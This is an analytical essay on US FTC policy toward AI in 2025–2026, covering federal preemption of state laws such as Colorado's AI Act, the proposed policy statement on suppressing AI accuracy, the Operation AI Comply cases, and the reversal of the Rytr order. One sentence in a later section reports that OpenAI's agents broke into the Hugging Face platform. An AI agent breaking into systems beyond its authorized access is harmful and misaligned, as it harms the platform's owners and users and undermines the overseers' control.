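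Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, came to much the same conclusion. In *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, Jung (2026) predicted that the FTC would soon try to preempt state law and argued that it had limited authority to do so. In a letter to the agency that March, TechFreedom (2026) stated that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law", and that federal law overrides state consumer protection laws only where the two cannot both stand. It added that guidance documents cannot create duties for anyone outside the executive branch, including state governments. Zweifel-Keegan, who was writing for companies, then advised them on what to do in the meantime.

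### A credit score in Colorado

He advised disclosure, writing that even if a state did require deceptive outputs, a company might comply with both laws "via a prominent user disclosure".

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the only state law that Trump's order named. It required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions about people. Suppose a company sells lenders software that predicts which applicants will repay. Its most accurate version is right about 90 borrowers in 100, but it approves 60 percent of applicants from one group and 40 percent from another. The company fears liability in Colorado, so it adjusts the software. The approval rates move to 55 and 48 percent, and the software is now right about 88 borrowers in 100.

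If the company still advertises its most accurate prediction, it misleads the lender about something that costs the lender money. The FTC could then bring a deception case, and Zweifel-Keegan warned that it could do so even if a state had required the output. If the company instead tells lenders plainly that it has adjusted the scores to narrow the gap between groups, and that this made them somewhat less accurate, there is no deception because the lender knows what it is buying. The company has also done what it thought Colorado required. If a company can obey both laws, the usual reason for saying that they conflict no longer applies.

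Zweifel-Keegan overstated this when he wrote that disclosure can "always" avoid deception. Customers have to notice and understand the disclosure, and a footnote will not make up for a false headline. Disclosure also does not answer a charge of unfairness. Still, it is cheap, and a company can use it without waiting for the courts.

### What the FTC proposed

The FTC published a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, more than six months after the order, and took comments until 31 July. It does not appear to have issued a final version.

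The FTC assumes that people expect AI systems to aim for accuracy, so a developer that steers its system toward another goal without telling users may deceive them. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), ordinary hallucinations, meaning false answers caused by the technology's limits, do not count as deception, though misstating how often they happen might. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that steering a system to comply with a state law can also be deceptive, and it names Colorado. In its announcement, the FTC called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

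But the agency also accepted that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" through truthful statements about its model's aims, as Zweifel-Keegan had suggested in December. This weakens the case for preemption, since a company that can avoid deception this way can comply with both laws. The FTC answered that companies would predictably hide such adjustments. That may be so, but the state law would not require them to break federal law.

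How much a company would have to disclose is less clear. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) reports that disclosures would have to be repeated, clear and conspicuous. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* found "relatively little guidance" on what would be enough in practice. It also notes that the statement itself preempts no state law and that the courts would have to decide whether the FTC's theory is right.

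Commenters from different camps objected to that theory. The International Center for Law & Economics thought implied preemption fits the FTC Act poorly. It suggested the agency may have meant only that obeying a state law is no defense to a Section 5 charge, which would be much easier to support. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. EFF (2026) argued that the agency cannot preempt laws that Congress has left in place, and that judging which AI outputs are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment. EFF would probably not accept Zweifel-Keegan's solution if the government imposed it, because on EFF's view compulsory disclaimers make the problem worse.

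In his column on the proposal, *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, Zweifel-Keegan called the theory "novel" but said little about preemption. He corrected the FTC's claim that Colorado's original law had created a "broad duty" to avoid outputs with unequal effects, noting that the law applied only to consequential decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. He was more sympathetic to the FTC's premise that consumers misunderstand these systems. Two former advisers to FTC commissioners, Gaurav Laroia and Charlotte Slaiman, had proposed a public education campaign modeled on the one tobacco companies paid for. He thought the remedy was probably a mix of such campaigns, honest marketing and good corporate governance.

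### The measure of truth

He also asked what the FTC would measure accuracy against. A model might faithfully reflect its training data even when the data are skewed, or its developer might choose data that better reflect the world. He had raised the problem in *The White House wants to require truth in AI outputs*, an IAPP column he wrote while a draft of the December order was circulating. He explained there that accuracy is a statistical measure, and that a model can be 99 percent accurate by its training data and still give untrue answers because the data are biased or incomplete. Anyone can check the answers to some questions, such as the population of Washington, but people disagree about questions that have no such answers.

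A lender using the credit software can check the "88 in 100" figure against whether borrowers repaid, but it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If past lenders turned down good borrowers from one group, the most "accurate" version of the software may repeat their mistakes, and the adjusted version could be closer to the truth. The FTC's theory works best where a company knows that it has traded accuracy for something else, and much less well where the accuracy itself is in dispute.

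### Congress, the states and the White House in 2026

In the same column, Zweifel-Keegan wrote that "you cannot preempt something with nothing," meaning that the federal government needs rules of its own to displace state rules. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, but K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) describes it as four pages of recommendations that preempt no state law. By mid-2026, a bipartisan bill had stalled over preemption, according to the consultancy ML Strategies, while Illinois had become the first state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models.

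Colorado retreated from its AI law because of a lawsuit. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recounts that the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the Justice Department joined a challenge to the law, and a court blocked the law three days later. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), legislators then replaced it with a narrower law that covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision. Zweifel-Keegan had expected any effect of the December order on compliance to "take a long time to materialize", but in Colorado it took about half a year. His suggestion that the order could dampen state laws simply by existing was more accurate, though Illinois was not deterred.

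That autumn he described a change of tone in Washington. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Trump still rejected calls for a slowdown, but officials began to repeat that existing laws apply to AI. Zweifel-Keegan reported in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had compared an AI agent to a tool whose user is responsible for what it does. Ferguson opposed new laws for now but said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan thought this created "a de facto federal standard" under which companies need detailed logs of who authorized each task and within what limits. Such logs are sensible, but Ferguson's remark at a conference has even less legal force than the policy statement that Zweifel-Keegan had rightly called nonbinding.

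By 4 December 2026, Zweifel-Keegan was writing about proposals to regulate the speed of AI development, especially where companies use AI to build better AI. *Everyone is talking about recursive self-improvement* describes a bipartisan House bill, the RSI Safety Act, that would require developers to report every quarter to a new Commerce Department office on how far they have automated their research and how closely people oversee it. Unlike the reporting duty in Biden's order, this one would be statutory, so a later president could not cancel it by executive order.

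## How did he expect the FTC's AI cases to fare under the new policy?

The week the AI Action Plan was released, Zweifel-Keegan wrote an IAPP column, "Can consumer protection enforcement unduly burden AI innovation?", about one of the plan's bullet points. In it, the White House wanted a review of every FTC investigation begun under Biden, to check for "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also wanted a review of all the FTC's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and changes "where appropriate" to any that imposed such a burden.

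He noticed that the bullet does not name who should carry out the review, whereas most items in the plan begin by naming an agency. He attributed this to the passive voice, but the sentence is actually a command with no named addressee. He thought a White House department might do the review but that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson's office probably would, and the FTC did.

He also saw no reason to think that the review would stop at AI companies. The instruction's wording supports him, since it limits only the investigations to the Biden years and covers orders against any company from any year. EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* read the instruction more narrowly, as a review of enforcement "specifically from the Biden administration". Zweifel-Keegan pointed out that every big technology company was under an FTC consent order, and asked whether these companies would start to argue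 that their orders hampered innovation.

He did not forecast how many orders would be set aside. He wrote that much depended on what the sitting commissioners considered an undue burden. He had some evidence of their views from their votes under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC during most of Biden's presidency.

### The cases both parties supported

On 25 September 2024, the FTC (2024) announced five AI cases as Operation AI Comply. Khan said the cases showed there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

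One of the FTC's AI cases was against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. The FTC approved the final order by 5 votes to 0 in January 2025. Under it, the company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

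Three more cases concerned online stores that AI was supposed to make profitable:

- Ascend Ecom charged customers tens of thousands of dollars to open stores on sites such as Amazon, and promised a five-figure monthly income by the second year. The FTC put their losses at $25 million or more and settled for a judgment of $25 million.
- Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training for almost $2,000 and ready-made stores for up to $35,000. It advertised profits of $10,000 a month. The FTC obtained a judgment of $9,786,124, which a court entered in May 2025.
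- FBA Machine promised a "7-figure business" and told customers it was "risk-free". The FTC, which had sued in June 2024, before the sweep, settled for a judgment of $15.7 million.

All three settlements permanently ban the sellers from the business opportunity trade. They also suspend part of each judgment because the defendants could not pay it, so the FTC will collect less than the full sums. The commission approved each settlement 3-0 after Trump removed its Democratic members. Republican commissioners therefore finished these cases on much the same terms Khan's FTC might have sought.

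Zweifel-Keegan explained this continuity by distinguishing false claims about AI from badly governed AI. He wrote that most of the Khan-era cases were about false claims and had bipartisan support. The most notable case about governance was the one against Rite Aid. DoNotPay could have sold the same chatbot lawfully by describing it honestly, but honest advertising would not have stopped Rite Aid's cameras from misidentifying customers.

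Ferguson (2024), then a commissioner in the minority, wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that he supported the DoNotPay case because the FTC was holding AI companies to the standards of honesty that apply in every industry. He did not want this confused with "the regulation of AI qua AI", meaning AI as such, for which Congress had given the agency no power. In one example that had little to do with technology, DoNotPay's website displayed a glowing quotation from the Los Angeles Times that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog the newspaper hosted for young people.

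This reasoning does not rule out cases like Rite Aid's. The ban on unfair practices also applies in every industry, and a store may violate it by having customers searched because of an untested system of any kind. Zweifel-Keegan's distinction describes which cases Republicans had supported, not a legal limit.

### The case against Rytr

The commission split 3 to 2 on the fifth case in the sweep, which involved Rytr. The company sold a writing assistant with 43 "use cases", such as emails, blogs and story plots. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, one use case produced testimonials and reviews and had been available since April 2021. The user chose a language and a tone, typed a few keywords, and received up to three versions to copy. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool wrote a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less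 and had a shinier coat.

A subscription with unlimited output cost $29 a month. The FTC counted 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services, and another generated over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

The Democratic majority's main charge was that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception; it did not accuse Rytr of lying to anyone. Under this doctrine, a company itself violates Section 5 if it gives someone else the means to mislead the public. The doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that sold falsely labeled wool to retailers, who knew the labels were false although shoppers did not. The majority also called Rytr's service unfair, saying it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews that readers could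 not tell from real ones, and alleged that the tool had "no or de minimis" legitimate use.

The law firm Kelley Drye found the main charge unusual. In *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, its lawyers explained that the FTC typically pairs such a charge with one alleging an underlying deception. They would have expected an allegation here about what Rytr's users had done with the reviews.

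In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) also based his dissent on the FTC's failure to identify a single Rytr review that anyone had published. He accepted that a supplier can be liable for misleading sales material, or for a product with no real use except breaking the law, such as the punch boards once made for illegal lotteries in shops. But he said a supplier of a product with honest uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive. Without that condition, he argued, the FTC could go after the makers of pencils and smartphones. He also thought the FTC's theory endangered free speech, since Rytr's product helps people write.

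The commissioners disagreed most directly about whether the tool had honest uses. Ferguson conceded that he might have supported the complaint if the tool had almost none, but he thought its value was obvious because a consumer could start from a draft and correct it.

The other Republican, Melissa Holyoak, addressed the unfairness charge in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024). She argued that the majority had treated drafts as if users posted them unread. A dog owner who reads the shampoo draft might remember that the pet has been shedding more, and say so in the review. She also objected to the FTC using settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject, because other companies read the settlements and change what they do. Zweifel-Keegan had described the same habit after Rite Aid, writing of a "common law of AI governance". Holyoak saw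 it as a reason for the agency to be careful about what it settled.

The FTC's outgoing majority finalized the settlement with Rytr on 16 December 2024. It barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews. The ban lasts 20 years, according to Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*. Seven months later, when Ferguson was chair, Zweifel-Keegan singled out the settlement as one that "could be ripe for re-examination".

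### How the FTC undid the order

He also described how the FTC could undo an order if the company agreed. Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission change an order when the facts or the law have changed, or when the public interest requires it. The commission first sends the company an "order to show cause", which sets out the proposed change and the reasons for it. The company then has 30 days to respond. If it does not object, the commissioners can vote to approve the change.

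The FTC set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025 through a shorter version of this procedure. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* relied on the public interest and cited the Action Plan's instruction. Rytr agreed to the change and waived its procedural rights, so the commission skipped the order to show cause and the 30 days. The vote was 2 to 0. Ferguson and Mark Meador were by then the only commissioners, and neither had voted for the original order.

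Zweifel-Keegan's account was accurate except that he did not mention that a company could waive the early steps. He had compared the unopposed route with two proceedings open in July 2025. In one, Meta was contesting changes to its order. In the other, Scott Zuckerman, who used to sell a "stalkerware" app (software for secretly monitoring someone's phone), had petitioned the FTC to change or cancel his order, and the agency had asked for public comments. The commission's order on Rytr mentions no public comments. The commission also acted without a petition, which Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) calls uncommon.

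That same week, Zweifel-Keegan had given a different account of the procedure in IAPP's *AI in every home*, its analysis of the Action Plan's public comments. He and Stephanie Forbes wrote that adjusting consent orders "is complex and requires judicial involvement". That claim is too broad, because whether a court must be involved depends on who issued the order.

The commission itself issued the Rytr and DoNotPay orders, so it can change them under Section 5(b) without a judge's approval. In the three online store cases, the FTC sued in federal court, and the settlements have the force of law only once a judge signs them. After that, the FTC has to ask the court for any change, even if the company wants it too. Rite Aid's settlement involves both kinds of order. The commission could revise its own 2010 order against the company, but a judge would have to approve any change to a court-entered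 ban on facial recognition.

The Rytr order was therefore about as easy to undo as an FTC order can be, because the commission had issued it itself, the company was happy to have it lifted, and the chairman had already argued against it in writing.

### Whether the reversal was right

The main argument for the reversal is that the FTC had not proved, or even alleged, enough. Its staff had Rytr's records and could count the reviews each subscriber generated, but the complaint does not identify a single fake review posted on a website. Nor does it allege that Rytr knew what its customers did with the text. A 20-year ban on a whole type of service is a heavy penalty on that evidence, and it would also have stopped Rytr from offering a tool for honest reviewers.

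However, the unfairness test covers practices that are "likely" to cause substantial injury, so the FTC did not strictly need to point to a published review. It is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to want 83,000 reviews of moving services. Holyoak herself conceded that some of the high-volume drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used". Ferguson's comparison with pencils also fails, because a pencil maker cannot see what its customers write, while Rytr could see from its records how many reviews each subscriber had generated.

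The commission's explanation in December 2025 was weaker than the two dissents. The commission said the complaint itself acknowledged an honest use for the tool, "creating an editable first draft of a review", but the paragraph it cited does not mention that use. In that paragraph, the FTC accused the service of producing "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort".

The burden on innovation also seems small. According to Holyoak, Rytr had stopped offering the review tool by the time the FTC announced the case, and the ban did not cover its tools for emails or blogs. The commission did not try to measure the burden. It reasoned that an order not based on a legal violation protects nobody and so burdens innovation unduly. On this reading, a company cannot escape an order just by showing that compliance is expensive, but also has to persuade the commission that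 the original case was bad.

The complaint against Rytr probably alleged too little to justify the ban. But it might have met even Ferguson's test if it had focused on the heaviest users and included evidence that they had posted the reviews and that Rytr had reason to know. Zweifel-Keegan took no side on this in July 2025, and he does not appear to have written about the reversal since.

### What became of the other orders

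The reversal did not lead to a series of others. DiResta's August survey for the law firm Holland & Knight, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026), discusses no other AI order that the commission had set aside. The DoNotPay order looks safe, because the commission cited it with approval when it cancelled Rytr's. The effect on investigations is harder to judge because the FTC usually keeps them confidential and can drop one without telling the public.

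At least one big platform made the argument that Zweifel-Keegan had foreseen. In May 2026, X petitioned the FTC over its privacy order, calling the order an unwarranted "substantial burden" that hampers innovation (MLex, 2026). The reasoning in Rytr's case would not help X much unless X could also show that the order had no sound legal basis.

A more general change might help more. According to Swift and Vasant (2026), in *US FTC chairman may revamp 20-year antitrust, consumer protection orders*, Ferguson has told his staff to examine whether the FTC's orders should still last 20 years, a policy that dates from 1995. He thinks the term is inconsistent with the practice of other federal enforcers. Shorter orders would help companies in every industry without requiring them to say anything about AI.

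Meanwhile, the FTC kept bringing cases about false claims. In March 2025 it sued Click Profit, another seller of online stores. Click Profit had promoted an "AI supercomputer," according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Shuts Down AI-Driven Business Opportunity Scheme*. The company's operators agreed to a permanent ban from the industry.

DiResta describes several other cases. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text that it said was developed on a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the model mainly to classify academic writing and that its accuracy claims for ordinary text therefore had no support. Air AI sold business opportunities built on conversational AI and promised high earnings and refunds. The proposed order against it includes an $18 million judgment and a ban on selling such opportunities.

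One of these cases concerned "Active Listening", an advertising service that supposedly used AI to target people based on conversations their devices had overheard. The FTC alleged that this claim was false, and that the sellers were instead buying email lists from data brokers and reselling them at a large markup. A media conglomerate agreed to pay $880,000, and two smaller companies agreed to pay $25,000 each.

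All these cases are of a kind Zweifel-Keegan said both parties had supported. DiResta calls the result a "dual approach", with less enforcement against AI products themselves and continued enforcement against deception. Proskauer likewise saw no "wholesale retreat" in the Rytr decision. New rules were unlikely to fill the gap on governance. In January 2026 Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules, Data Privacy + Security Insider reported.

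But the policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 would expand the category of false claims to include undisclosed steering, even by a developer that never advertised anything like a robot lawyer. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) calls this "a fairly aggressive theory of regulating AI models". To bring such a case, the FTC would have to examine how a company designed its system and why. That is close to the supervision of AI itself that Ferguson said Congress had never authorized, and it makes Zweifel-Keegan's distinction less useful for predicting which companies the agency will pursue.
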